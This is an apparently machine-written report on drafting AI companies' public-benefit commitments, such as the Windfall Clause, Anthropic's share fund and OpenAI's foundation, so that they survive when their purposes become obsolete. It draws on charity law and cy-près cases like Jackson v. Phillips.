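# Writing AI benefit commitments that stay faithful when their purposes become obsolete

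## What an AI benefit commitment is, and how its purpose can become obsolete

An AI benefit commitment is a promise, intended to be binding, to give some of the gains from artificial intelligence to the public or to a stated cause. Some companies building the most advanced AI have made one. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the business's board and owns a large part of its stock. Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Outside the companies, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms pledge, long before they have the money, to donate part of any extremely large profits.

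Unlike ordinary corporate giving, these promises are often written many years before they are due. A company that supports a food bank knows the need and roughly what a meal costs, but a company that promises to share the gains from advanced AI does not know how large the gains will be or who will most need them, and it may not exist in its present form when they arrive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds a right to extra shares that pays out only after fifteen years. O'Keefe and colleagues set their worked example in 2060. Drafters still have to write in the language of their own time. Founders of charities have faced the same problem for centuries, and most of the useful experience comes from them.

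### Who can enforce a promise and who can change it

The legal form of a promise determines who can go to court when the company breaks it and who can rewrite it when circumstances change. A company can choose from six forms and combine them.

The weakest kind of commitment is a *public statement*. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, which that person can normally enforce. Humanity cannot sue, and a sentence on a website does not by itself give anyone the right to sue on its behalf. The company can also change the sentence when it likes. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing. Fortune (2026) found that the 2016 and 2017 filings also described the goal as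 "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The present mission includes neither. OpenAI also issued new principles in 2026, which a comparison on index.vn describes as a shift from commitments by OpenAI towards suggestions for everyone else.

Google did not bind itself when it put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) recalls. A state can sue a company that misleads the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI invokes the state's unfair-competition law and refers to assurances that OpenAI gave about how strictly it controlled tests of its experimental models. Such a suit can punish deception, but it is poorly suited to making a company hand over profits it once said it would share.

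A *contract* gives someone other than the company the right to sue if the company breaks its promise. The parties can also agree to change or cancel it, so a contract for the public's benefit protects the public only about as far as the other party is willing to insist on it. The Foundation's right to extra shares comes from a contract with OpenAI Group, the for-profit business. When that business took its present form in October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on its board, so almost the same people would have had to decide whether OpenAI Group had broken the contract and whether to sue. Public officials are more independent counterparties. California and Delaware obtained undertakings from OpenAI during the restructuring. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of that restructuring, considers the most important one to be that directors must consider only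 the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

A company can write a public purpose into its *corporate charter*, the founding document it files with the state. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' returns. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the effect to Ortutay using Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He said directors of an ordinary company would have had to accept so high a price even if they distrusted the buyer, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

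The charter protects directors who want to keep the promise but does little to make other directors keep it. Stockholders with a large enough holding can bring a claim, but TIME found no obvious way for the public to do so, and a person it interviewed called the corporate form "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors and stockholders can also amend the charter together, and keeping the promise costs the stockholders money.

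A *controlling share* changes who picks the directors. Anthropic issued a special class of stock, with voting power and almost no financial value, to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023) describes the terms, which its authors helped to draft as the company's outside lawyers. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley, Berger and Simmerman mention no such right for the public. Most changes need the trustees' consent, but a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can amend the trust without it. In early October 2026, outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be, because the trust agreement was not public (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

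The *charitable trust* has the longest record of keeping a promise in force after its maker has died. A founder (the "settlor" in legal terms) hands property to trustees, who legally own it but may use it only for the public purpose the founder has set, such as relieving poverty or advancing education. The founder normally cannot take the property back. The law stops most private trusts from tying up property indefinitely, but it exempts charitable trusts, which can last forever (in perpetuity).

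A trust with a public purpose is harder to enforce. If a trust supports a named grandchild, the grandchild will notice when the money disappears and can sue. No single resident owns a share of a trust for the poor of a town, so the attorney general, the government's chief legal officer, sues on the public's behalf. Some American states let others sue too, and the Michigan Legislature's *Charitable trusts; purposes; enforcement* includes the founder and named beneficiaries. Trustees cannot rewrite the purpose on their own unless the founder allowed it, but a court can. When a purpose fails, the court may redirect the money to a similar one, a power known as cy-près. In Oregon, whose statute PocketLaw publishes, a court may modify or end a charitable trust only if the attorney general is a party to the case, which makes a private settlement much harder.

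All of this depends on an official who pays attention. A ProMarket article (2024) called state attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. But the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a case in which Rob Bonta's office spent a year and a half on OpenAI's plans and won concessions meant to keep charitable assets in their intended use. (OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit corporation, whose assets the state supervises much as it does a trust's.) Few charities are as famous as OpenAI, so this case is weak evidence about the attention an ordinary one gets.

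A legislature can also impose an obligation by *statute*, for instance a tax on very large AI profits, which would apply to every firm, including those that never promised anything. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be preferable overall to a voluntary pledge, but they point out that a tax needs a political majority and that a pledge could spread money across borders in a way that most taxes do not. If the majority changes, the next legislature can also repeal the statute.

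### Five ways a purpose becomes obsolete

The Charities Act 2011 lists, under the heading *Cy-près powers and variation of charters*, the occasions when the purpose of a charity in England and Wales has failed badly enough to be changed. These occasions fit AI commitments fairly well, but with an important gap.

A purpose can become obsolete because it has been *achieved*. Curing diseases is one of the OpenAI Foundation's first programmes. Suppose a company had promised money only for curing one disease, and researchers using AI found the cure six years later. Any unspent money would then have nothing left to fund. The Act covers purposes that trustees have fulfilled as far as they can, and those that someone else has since provided for.

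The *beneficiaries can vanish*. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might pay specific populations directly, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a need. A fund for translators who had lost their work to AI might have many claimants in 2030. By 2080 most of them would be dead, and few people would have entered the trade since.

*The money can outgrow the purpose.* The growth of AI companies makes this possible for causes that hold their shares. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and by December 2026 the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation will not run out of uses for its money because its concern is all of humanity, but a fund for translators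 with that much money would. Anthropic's fund could grow faster than Anthropic itself, because the board may add 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund starts with 5% of the shares. If the board adds 2% after the first 50% rise, the fund would hold 7%, worth 10.5% of the baseline value, so it would more than double while the company grew by half.

A *trigger or measure can lose its meaning*. OpenAI's 2018 Charter depends on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But which work is economically valuable changes over time. When machines do a task for almost nothing, its price may fall sharply, and the work that remains valuable may be whatever people still do better. Two honest readers could then disagree for years about whether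 AGI had arrived, because one counted the work that was valuable in 2018 and the other counted the work that was valuable at the time. The Act covers an older version of this problem, where a founder defined the purpose by a district that has since ceased to be a unit.

Finally, *the body that owed the promise can be reorganised*. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described an arrangement in which any value above a cap on investors' profits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. By the end of October OpenAI had replaced that arrangement with ordinary shares. Reorganisation can also be a way out of a promise. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that was supposed to guard its social mission. Fortune (2026) reported that its parent company, Unilever, fell out with the brand's guardians and then spun off its ice-cream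 businesses. After that the guardians could impose no more costs on Unilever.

The Act's list does not cover a promisor that has changed form. It hardly needs to, because the founder of a trust has already given the property away, and a court can appoint a new trustee if one dies or resigns. Most AI commitments, however, concern money that does not exist yet, so they depend on the company still existing in a recognisable form when payment is due.

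### Words, purpose and the two dangers

Until a commitment's purpose becomes obsolete, one course of action satisfies both the founder's words and the founder's aim. Afterwards, the two require different actions. Trustees of the translators' fund who followed the founder's words would keep advertising for translators while the money went unspent, when the founder's aim would be better served by helping whichever workers AI had displaced most recently.

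Most people would prefer the second, but it requires somebody to decide what the founder wanted, and the document may not make that clear. The founder may have chosen translators because AI had put them out of work, or because the founder loved languages. English courts have to weigh three factors in such cases, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists in its account of one hearing: the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purposes, and the need for purposes that are suitable and effective in current conditions. These factors can conflict. A language school would be closer to the original purpose, but accountants might now have the greater need.

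A commitment as broad as "the benefit of humanity" will never become obsolete, but it is also very hard to breach. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley really do think their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in that world might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that safety and social benefit go hand in hand with commercial success. They may be right, but anyone who believes this can defend almost any profitable decision as serving the mission, and outsiders have no agreed test for disputing it.

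A drafter therefore faces two dangers. *Rigidity* means that a promise is kept to the letter after its wording has stopped doing any good. *Capture* means that managers, a company or a state take over the promise and use it for their own ends. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, thinks capture by financial interests is already the rule. Lévesque compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions in favour of financial interest, largely because AI is so expensive to build. Three companies with the same need for capital are too few to show whether a better-drafted structure would prevent capture. The *Harvard Law Review*, in *Developments in the Law*, adds that the surrounding technology industry may be a bigger threat to private AI companies than traditional shareholders are. If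 so, a clause that restrains only shareholders would not address it.

Any power to adapt a promise can also be used to divert it, so protecting a commitment against obsolescence tends to make diversion easier, and protecting it against diversion tends to make obsolescence more likely. Anthropic set up its fund as a company it wholly owns, rather than a charity, and said it did so to be able to switch between forms of giving. It ruled out lobbying and political donations and left nearly everything else open. That freedom will be valuable if the needs of 2040 look nothing like those of 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic controls the fund, its board decides whether to add the extra shares, and the company decides what counts as public benefit. If Anthropic had given the shares to an independent charity, it would have lost some of that freedom, but an attorney general could have supervised them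 as charitable assets.

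## The Windfall Clause: a profit-sharing promise made in advance

The Windfall Clause is the most detailed attempt to write an AI benefit commitment as a contract. The idea came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligent machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom suggested that a company could promise early on to give humanity all its profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. Shareholders would keep the rest. No company came near that figure, so the early promise would cost investors almost nothing.

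Inflation and economic growth make any threshold fixed in dollars easier to reach over time. In fifty years, a trillion dollars might be an ordinary annual profit for a large company. In their full 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues therefore measured profit against world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They call a company's annual profit a windfall once it reaches about 1% of world output.

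### The schedule and a worked payment

The illustrative schedule works like income-tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. With world output now at roughly $120 trillion a year, a company that earned $2 trillion before tax would owe the following.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Size of the slice | Rate | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
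| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | Everything beyond | 50% | Nothing |

The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of the profit. A company earning $200 billion would owe only $800 million. When O'Keefe and colleagues drew up the brackets, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm that would have owed anything.

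The payments below 1% are small on purpose. A company that has paid a little every year will struggle to argue later that it never meant to bind itself, and the people who receive the money can work out how to spend it while little is at stake.

Unlike Bostrom's fixed sum, the Windfall Clause adjusts as the economy grows, because what a company owes depends on its profit as a share of world output. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion. With today's output, it would owe about $771 billion on the same profit, which would be a much larger share of the economy.

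O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what signing would cost a hypothetical company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion every year from 2060. Discounting the future payments at 10% a year, they put the cost at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The estimate is very sensitive to the odds and the date. By the same arithmetic, a company with a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years would give up about $170 billion. Companies are most likely to sign when a windfall is remote, which is also when drafters know least about what they are defining.

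### Making the promise binding

Courts do not usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. A contract normally needs *consideration*, meaning that each side gives something. The recipient could supply it by agreeing to set up spending programmes and to publicise the company's generosity. American courts can also enforce a promise that others have reasonably relied on, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, and many apply it generously to charitable pledges. In England a formal deed can make a one-sided promise enforceable, but the court will only award damages, not order the company to perform.

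Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give so much away. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, allows corporate gifts, but its courts expect them to be reasonable and treat the federal tax deduction limit, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company well into the clause's 20% bracket would exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signs it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually gained him more than $5.3 billion. Facebook had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year, so the grant was probably reasonable at the time. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series that its author shelved in 2023, finds no breach of directors' duties under English law either.

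This defence depends on the windfall being unlikely, so it is weaker now than it was in 2020. A company that has already signed is in a better position. Delaware courts generally allow three years for such a challenge, starting when the directors sign the contract, so shareholders who first objected in 2060 would be decades too late.

The company could also promise shares instead of cash. It might issue non-voting stock to the recipient once its profits or market value passed a set level, or give the recipient bonds that convert into stock only after a windfall. New investors could then buy a class of shares with first claim on profits, so the promise would be less likely to push them toward competitors that had not signed. A promise of shares may also be easier to enforce. English courts regard some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over than to order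 it to pay money.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of recipient open but sketch some possibilities. One is a panel of experts that funds the most cost-effective projects for human welfare, and another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. They also describe a fund that would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger. The goals have a 2030 deadline, so they may lapse before any windfall arrives. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that once the goals are met, the fund could move on to other matters of global agreement, such as human rights or environmental treaties. This sensibly provides for success, but not for the more likely case in which 2030 passes with the goals unmet and governments replace them.

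Whoever receives the money also needs supervision. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow law professor Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter give a named outsider the right to monitor its managers and sue them. The public would not have to rely on a busy attorney general for this.

### If the company refuses to pay

A refusal to pay is easiest to deal with after the profits have appeared in the accounts, because the sum owed can then be calculated. Collecting it may still be hard, since the defendant would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the possibility that it would bribe or threaten judges and officials. Their suggested protections include making the company pay the recipient's legal fees and giving the recipient any AI that the company could use to gain an advantage in court.

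The bigger gap concerns a breach that comes before the windfall. Suppose a company violates the contract by selling its most promising technology to an outsider while the profits are still hypothetical. An English court would try to put the recipient where it would have been had the company kept its word, so it would have to estimate the chance of a windfall. If the judge thinks that chance is mere speculation, the recipient gets nothing for it. The court could instead order *specific performance*, which makes the company carry out the contract. But it will not do this where damages seem adequate, or where the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the sale itself can rule out this remedy.

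A company could calculate that breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it. If it owed $170.8 billion and had a 30% chance of losing in court, breaking the promise would cost it about $51 billion on average, plus legal fees. *England & Wales & Windfalls* treats the lack of remedies as the clause's most serious problem in English law and finds no easy fix.

The parties could agree to let experts set the damages for a broken promise, but the company would push for sceptics, and a panel chosen in 2026 may be badly out of date by 2045. They could state in the contract that a windfall is not mere speculation, but an English judge might strike that out as a penalty if it led to billions in damages for profits that might never have come. Judges may be becoming less sceptical of such profits, though. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the value of 5% of Anthropic at around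 $70 billion, which implies about $1.4 trillion for the whole company. Valuations like that make it harder than it was in 2020 to convince a judge that vast AI profits are unrealistic.

English law also offers less protection against loopholes. American contract law implies a duty of good faith, and O'Keefe and colleagues rely on it to cover some evasions they did not foresee. English courts rarely imply such a duty and often read written ones narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the agreement's purpose in its opening recitals, adding both general and specific duties of good faith, and banning particular acts. The bans would be the easiest part to enforce at first, but they would also become outdated the fastest, because each one targets a particular trick. The statement of purpose is likely to be more useful to a judge in 2060 who has to apply old definitions to a company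 that no longer fits them.

Competition law is a smaller worry. If several developers signed and publicly encouraged others to follow, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority might regard this as coordination between rivals. Their agreements would then be void in UK law, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely but advises signatories to keep fairly quiet and to ask the regulator for an informal opinion first. Keeping quiet would weaken the incentive to sign, since O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to do so partly for the goodwill of customers, staff and governments.

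### Who controls the money, and whether it fuels a race

A chief executive who owns 3% of a company gains about three cents from each extra dollar of profit. If the clause let management decide where the donations went, the same executive might direct fifty cents of that dollar. That would make winning the AI race more attractive to the person who decides how fast the company develops AI. Shareholders could instead direct the donations in proportion to their holdings, but those who already give to charity might give less elsewhere, in which case the clause would change little.

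An independent recipient is a better answer. O'Keefe and colleagues use one in all their sketches, although they also list giving companies some influence over spending as a way to get them to sign. A drafter should expect companies to ask for that influence.

Another argument for the clause is that it would slow a race. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to an earlier model of companies competing to build a transformative AI system. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a company minds losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

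When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Under the clause the winner gives away part of the prize, so companies mind losing less. If the pledged share is *p*, and *d* measures how much companies dislike the donations on the same scale as enmity, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*). When the winner pledges half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to about 0.65, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives away.

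Bova and colleagues found that companies gain from signing in a wide range of settings, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. They also found that companies mostly would not want to leave once they learned who was ahead, though the leader would prefer a weaker clause.

These results come from pledges much larger than any in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, under which the company earning $2 trillion would give away about 8.5% of its profit. Putting that share into the formula, with the other numbers unchanged, raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. A clause written to share wealth would therefore do little to slow a race, at least in this model.

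The model also has a single winner, and a disaster in it destroys the prize for every company equally. A company that expected to escape the worst of a disaster would have less reason to sign. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, and getting them all to join would take the kind of public recruitment that the English analysis advises against.

### Would the wording last?

The measure of profit is the first weak point. O'Keefe and colleagues define it as income before income taxes, and they note that a company could keep it low through unnecessary capital spending. They leave for later how to let companies reinvest prudently without punishing them for it. That question matters a great deal for AI companies, because they can spend almost any sum on computing power.

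If the company that earned $2 trillion had rented another $800 billion of computing power and recorded the whole cost that year, its profit would have been $1.2 trillion and its payment $10.8 billion instead of $170.8 billion. (Buying the machines would usually spread the cost over several years.) Directors could honestly say every year for decades that they needed the computers to keep up with competitors, while the company became the most powerful in the world without ever reporting a windfall. A clause based on market value would require payment in this case, since investors would price in the growth, but it could also require payment from a company that was losing money.

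World output is a steadier measure than a sum in dollars, but somebody has to calculate it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using the estimates of a body such as the World Bank. However, statisticians publish more than one figure. The $120 trillion above converts each country's output at market exchange rates. Adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries, world output is roughly $200 trillion. On that figure, the $2 trillion profit only just reaches the 1% line, and the company owes about $18 billion, roughly a tenth of what it would owe using market exchange rates. The wording "world output as estimated by the World Bank" would therefore leave more than $150 billion open to dispute.

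The statistics may also track the economy less well over time. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may get far more of it while its recorded value shrinks, and the brackets would then lag behind the real economy. Naming a substitute measure in advance would help if a statistical body closed or changed its methods.

The brackets are also designed for a single winner. If ten companies each earned 0.9% of world output, or $1.08 trillion, each would owe $9.6 billion. Together they would pay $96 billion on profits of $10.8 trillion, while a single company with the same total profit would owe about $1.9 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues were most worried about extreme concentration, so the low figure may be what they intended, but the public might well feel entitled to more. A regulator that broke up a signatory would accidentally reduce the payments in the same way.

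O'Keefe and colleagues address reorganisation by having the clause bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary. Paying out the money as dividends would not help a signatory avoid its obligation, because the law requires a company to provide for its debts first.

They are less convincing on sales of technology. They argue that shareholders gain nothing from a sale, because the clause applies to the price as profit. That holds when buyers know what they are getting. But suppose buyers see a 5% chance that the technology will earn $2 trillion a year indefinitely. Discounted at 10%, those earnings would be worth $20 trillion, so a 5% chance of them is worth $1 trillion. A sale at that price falls below the 1% line, and the seller owes about $9 billion. If it had kept the technology, its expected payments under the clause would have been worth about $85 billion. Applying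 the clause to any buyer would prevent this loss, but buyers would pay less for technology that carried the obligation.

The signatory can also change the contract if the recipient agrees. A recipient that depends on the company for money or appointments may be willing to release it from its promise, and no court would find a breach. OpenAI ended its cap on investors' profits, a similar commitment, when it reorganised in 2025.

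O'Keefe and colleagues planned for one future event, a heavy tax on AI profits. They think a legitimate global tax should replace the clause but a badly designed national one should not. Because nobody could write that distinction in advance, they propose letting a signatory petition an independent body to decide whether a particular tax qualifies. The promise can then adapt without leaving the decision to the company, though this depends on who appoints the body.

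### The Windfall Trust and the missing signatories

Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* describes a project to set up a recipient for windfall money before there is any. The Trust would hold assets belonging to all humanity and pay a basic income, beginning with the poorest people. Its founders have been comparing legal forms, including a Guernsey trust, a Swiss association and the waqf, an Islamic endowment whose long history this report discusses later. Yelizarova thinks the project's success will depend on making its legal design fit a world that is hard to predict.

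As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause, so the Trust has had no windfall to distribute. It has done only preparatory work on law, governance and methods of payment.

Anthropic's new fund is the closest any company has come so far to signing the Windfall Clause. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026) described the fund's 5% of shares as an initial allocation. The fund resembles the share-based version of the clause, and because it does not wait for a windfall, spending on computers cannot postpone it. But because Anthropic owns the recipient, the fund is not bound by the rules for nonprofit foundations, which, as Digital Journal pointed out, must give away at least a set fraction of their assets every year and make their tax returns public. O'Keefe and colleagues would also require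 a company to issue more shares as its value rose, while Anthropic has left that choice to its board.

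## Jackson v. Phillips and the cy-près rule

The drafters of a Windfall Clause have to anticipate nearly everything, because a court will usually enforce a contract as the parties wrote it. The founder of a charitable trust needs less foresight, because if the trust's purpose fails, a court can redirect the gift to a similar purpose through cy-près (pronounced "see-pray", from the Norman French for "as near as possible"). The best-known American statement of the rule comes from *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a dispute over the will of the Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson. He had left money to help end slavery, and slavery ended before his trustees had spent it all.

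### Jackson's three gifts

Jackson died in 1861. His will gave $10,000 to a board of trustees that included his brother Edmund and the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips. They were to spend it on books, newspapers and lectures that would "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". The same board received $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. A second board, on which Phillips sat with Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony, received $5,000 to secure laws that would let women vote, hold office and own property on the same terms as men. The rest of the estate was to support Jackson's three children while they lived, and much of it could then pass to the two boards.

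Edmund, who was also the executor, asked the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court whether the gifts were valid. Jackson's daughter Harriette Palmer and her family argued that they were not, in which case the money would go to Jackson's heirs. The court heard the case in 1863 and again in November 1865. The next month the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, so the lawyers returned in 1866 to argue whether the trustees still had anything to do.

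### The line between charity and politics

A trust with no time limit and no named beneficiaries is valid only if its purpose is charitable. Justice Horace Gray, who wrote the judgment, described a charity as a gift that benefits an indefinite number of people in a way existing law allows, for instance by educating them or relieving their suffering. He relied on an English statute of 1601, whose examples of charity include the "relief or redemption of prisoners and captives".

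The heirs argued that England was encouraging the slave trade in 1601, so Parliament could hardly have had enslaved Africans in mind. Gray accepted the history but saw no reason to exclude them. The heirs also argued that changing public opinion was too vague a purpose, and that a campaign against slavery was an attack on the Constitution. Gray answered that books and lectures were ordinary means of public education, and that the trustees could lawfully persuade owners to free people voluntarily. He would have struck the gift down if the trustees could have carried it out only by political agitation or by inciting revolts.

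The gift for fugitives was harder to defend. In 1861 the Constitution still gave slaveholders a claim to people who had escaped to free states. Jackson had written of "this infamous Union", and Gray suspected that he would have been pleased to see the trustees break the law. But the will did not require them to, and the trustees could have fed and sheltered people who had escaped, or bought their freedom. When a founder's words cover both lawful and unlawful uses, the court keeps the gift and limits it to the lawful ones.

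The women's rights gift failed because Jackson had described its purpose as securing "the passage of laws". Gray reasoned that judges must apply the law as it stands and cannot give special protection to a trust for changing it. Without charitable status, a trust with no time limit was void. Jackson had paid the $5,000 during his lifetime, so the ruling mattered most for a third of the remaining estate, which was due to go to the same board after the deaths of his daughter Eliza Eddy and her daughter. Gray awarded that share to the heirs.

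The gifts differed largely in their drafting. Both paid for books and lectures, and both causes eventually needed a constitutional amendment, but Jackson described one gift by the opinion he hoped to create and the other by the laws he wanted passed. A gift to educate the public about the position of women might well have survived. American courts have since become more tolerant of charities that seek legal reform, but English courts still refuse charitable status to a trust whose main purpose is to change the law. If an AI company set up an English trust "to secure a universal basic income", it could therefore be refused charitable status, while a trust to relieve poverty caused by AI probably would not be.

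Gray also struck out Jackson's instruction that the trustees could spend the money "without any responsibility to any one". A founder who wants the permanence that the law reserves for public charities cannot take away the public's means of supervising them. The same rule applies to a company that wants its commitment to last forever as a charitable trust.

### A purpose achieved before the money was spent

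After abolition, the heirs argued that Jackson had wanted to free enslaved people, not to educate or clothe them. His purpose was therefore complete, they said, and the rest of the money should go back to the family.

Gray replied that the gifts had taken effect when Jackson died, while the trustees could still carry them out exactly, and that property that has passed to charity stays there. It made no difference that the court had been holding the money since. Gray treated the case as if the trustees had been running the trust for a century before abolition.

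He also read Jackson's aims broadly, as immediately the moral education of the public and ultimately a better condition for Black Americans. Abolition had achieved neither. Jackson had hoped that the trustees would become a permanent organisation and attract donations from "the friends of the slave". He set no end date for the anti-slavery gifts, but the women's board was to last only "until the rights of women shall be established equal with those of men". If Jackson had put a similar phrase in the anti-slavery gift, the heirs would have had a much better case.

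English judges had dealt before with charities whose purposes had been achieved or become outdated. Elizabeth I had founded a hospital for forty lepers. By the time Lord Eldon considered its future, leprosy had almost disappeared from England and three inmates remained. He approved a plan to turn the hospital into a general infirmary that gave priority to any lepers who came.

Two gifts for freeing captives show how a donor's wording can limit where a court later sends the money. Lady Mico left £1,000 in 1670 to redeem "poor slaves", probably with captives in North Africa in mind. By 1827 the fund had grown a hundredfold. After Parliament abolished slavery in the British colonies, her broad wording allowed the court to spend the money on schools for the people freed there. Thomas Betton's will of 1723 set aside half the income of a fund for British slaves "in Turkey or Barbary". Trustees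 found few of them over the next century, and the money piled up. Because Betton had named the places, the court refused to send his money to the colonies and gave it to charity schools in England and Wales instead.

### Where the money went

The court asked a master, an official who investigates and reports to the judges, to propose new uses. Of the $2,000 for fugitives, $1,049.90 was left. The trustees unanimously suggested spending it on poor Black people in and around Boston. The master agreed because the sum was too small to spread widely. The court added that people who had escaped from slavery should come first.

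Four of the seven trustees who had accepted the job wanted to divide the larger fund between the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a New York weekly, and the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools across the South. The other three wanted to give it all to the Commission, and the master sided with them. The newspaper sold no more than 3,000 copies and filled much of its space with political demands, including the impeachment of the president. The master thought that educating people who had just been freed was the closest thing to freeing people, and the court approved his plan.

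By the time the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), the trustees had held the money for over a year without passing it on. Four of them, including Phillips and Edmund Jackson, wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black men the vote, which they believed Francis Jackson would have preferred. The court told them they had to obey its order, and that a campaign for the vote was political and so not charitable in any case. The four said they would rather lose their positions than carry out the order, and the court removed them.

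Jackson's own brother was among the four, and they had a better claim than any judge to know what he would have wanted. They were also right about the need, since for much of the next century Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. Under cy-près, a court chooses the nearest purpose that the law counts as charitable, which may be quite different from what the founder would have chosen. The process is also slow. Eight years after Jackson's death, the remainder of his main gift was still unspent.

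### The Crown's power and Da Costa v. De Pas

The heirs had told the court that cy-près was "fitted only for a government of men" and had no place in a republic. They had some historical support, because the English had used the name for two different powers. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) describes both. If a founder had left money to trustees for a stated charitable purpose, judges looked for the closest workable substitute. But if the purpose was illegal, or the founder had given money to charity in general without naming a trustee, the Crown could decide where it went. This second power was a royal prerogative, and the king did not have to consider the founder's wishes.

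The most notorious example is *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754). In his 1739 will, Elias de Pas, a Jewish man living in England, left £1,200 to found a yeshiva, a school for the study of Jewish law. The court held the gift illegal as a "superstitious use", which, as *An aborted attempt to establish an English yeshiva 270 years ago* (2009) explains, meant devotion to the wrong religion. The court could have returned the money to the estate, but it asked the Crown instead, and the king gave the money to London's Foundling Hospital to pay for a preacher and teach the children Christianity. Catholics were in the same position. *Philadelphia Baptist Ass'n v. Smith & Robertson* mentions a gift for educating poor children as Catholics that an English court left for the king to decide.

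Vague gifts could also go to the king. Lopez describes a seventeenth-century bequest to the poor in general, which the king used to teach mathematics to forty boys training as navigators. Lord Eldon reduced the Crown's share of such cases in *Moggridge v. Thackwell* at the start of the nineteenth century. A woman had left money to James Vaston to distribute to charities of his choice, recommending poor clergymen with large families, but he died before she did. Eldon decided that she had wanted above all to give to charity and that Vaston was only her means of doing it, so the court could choose the recipients.

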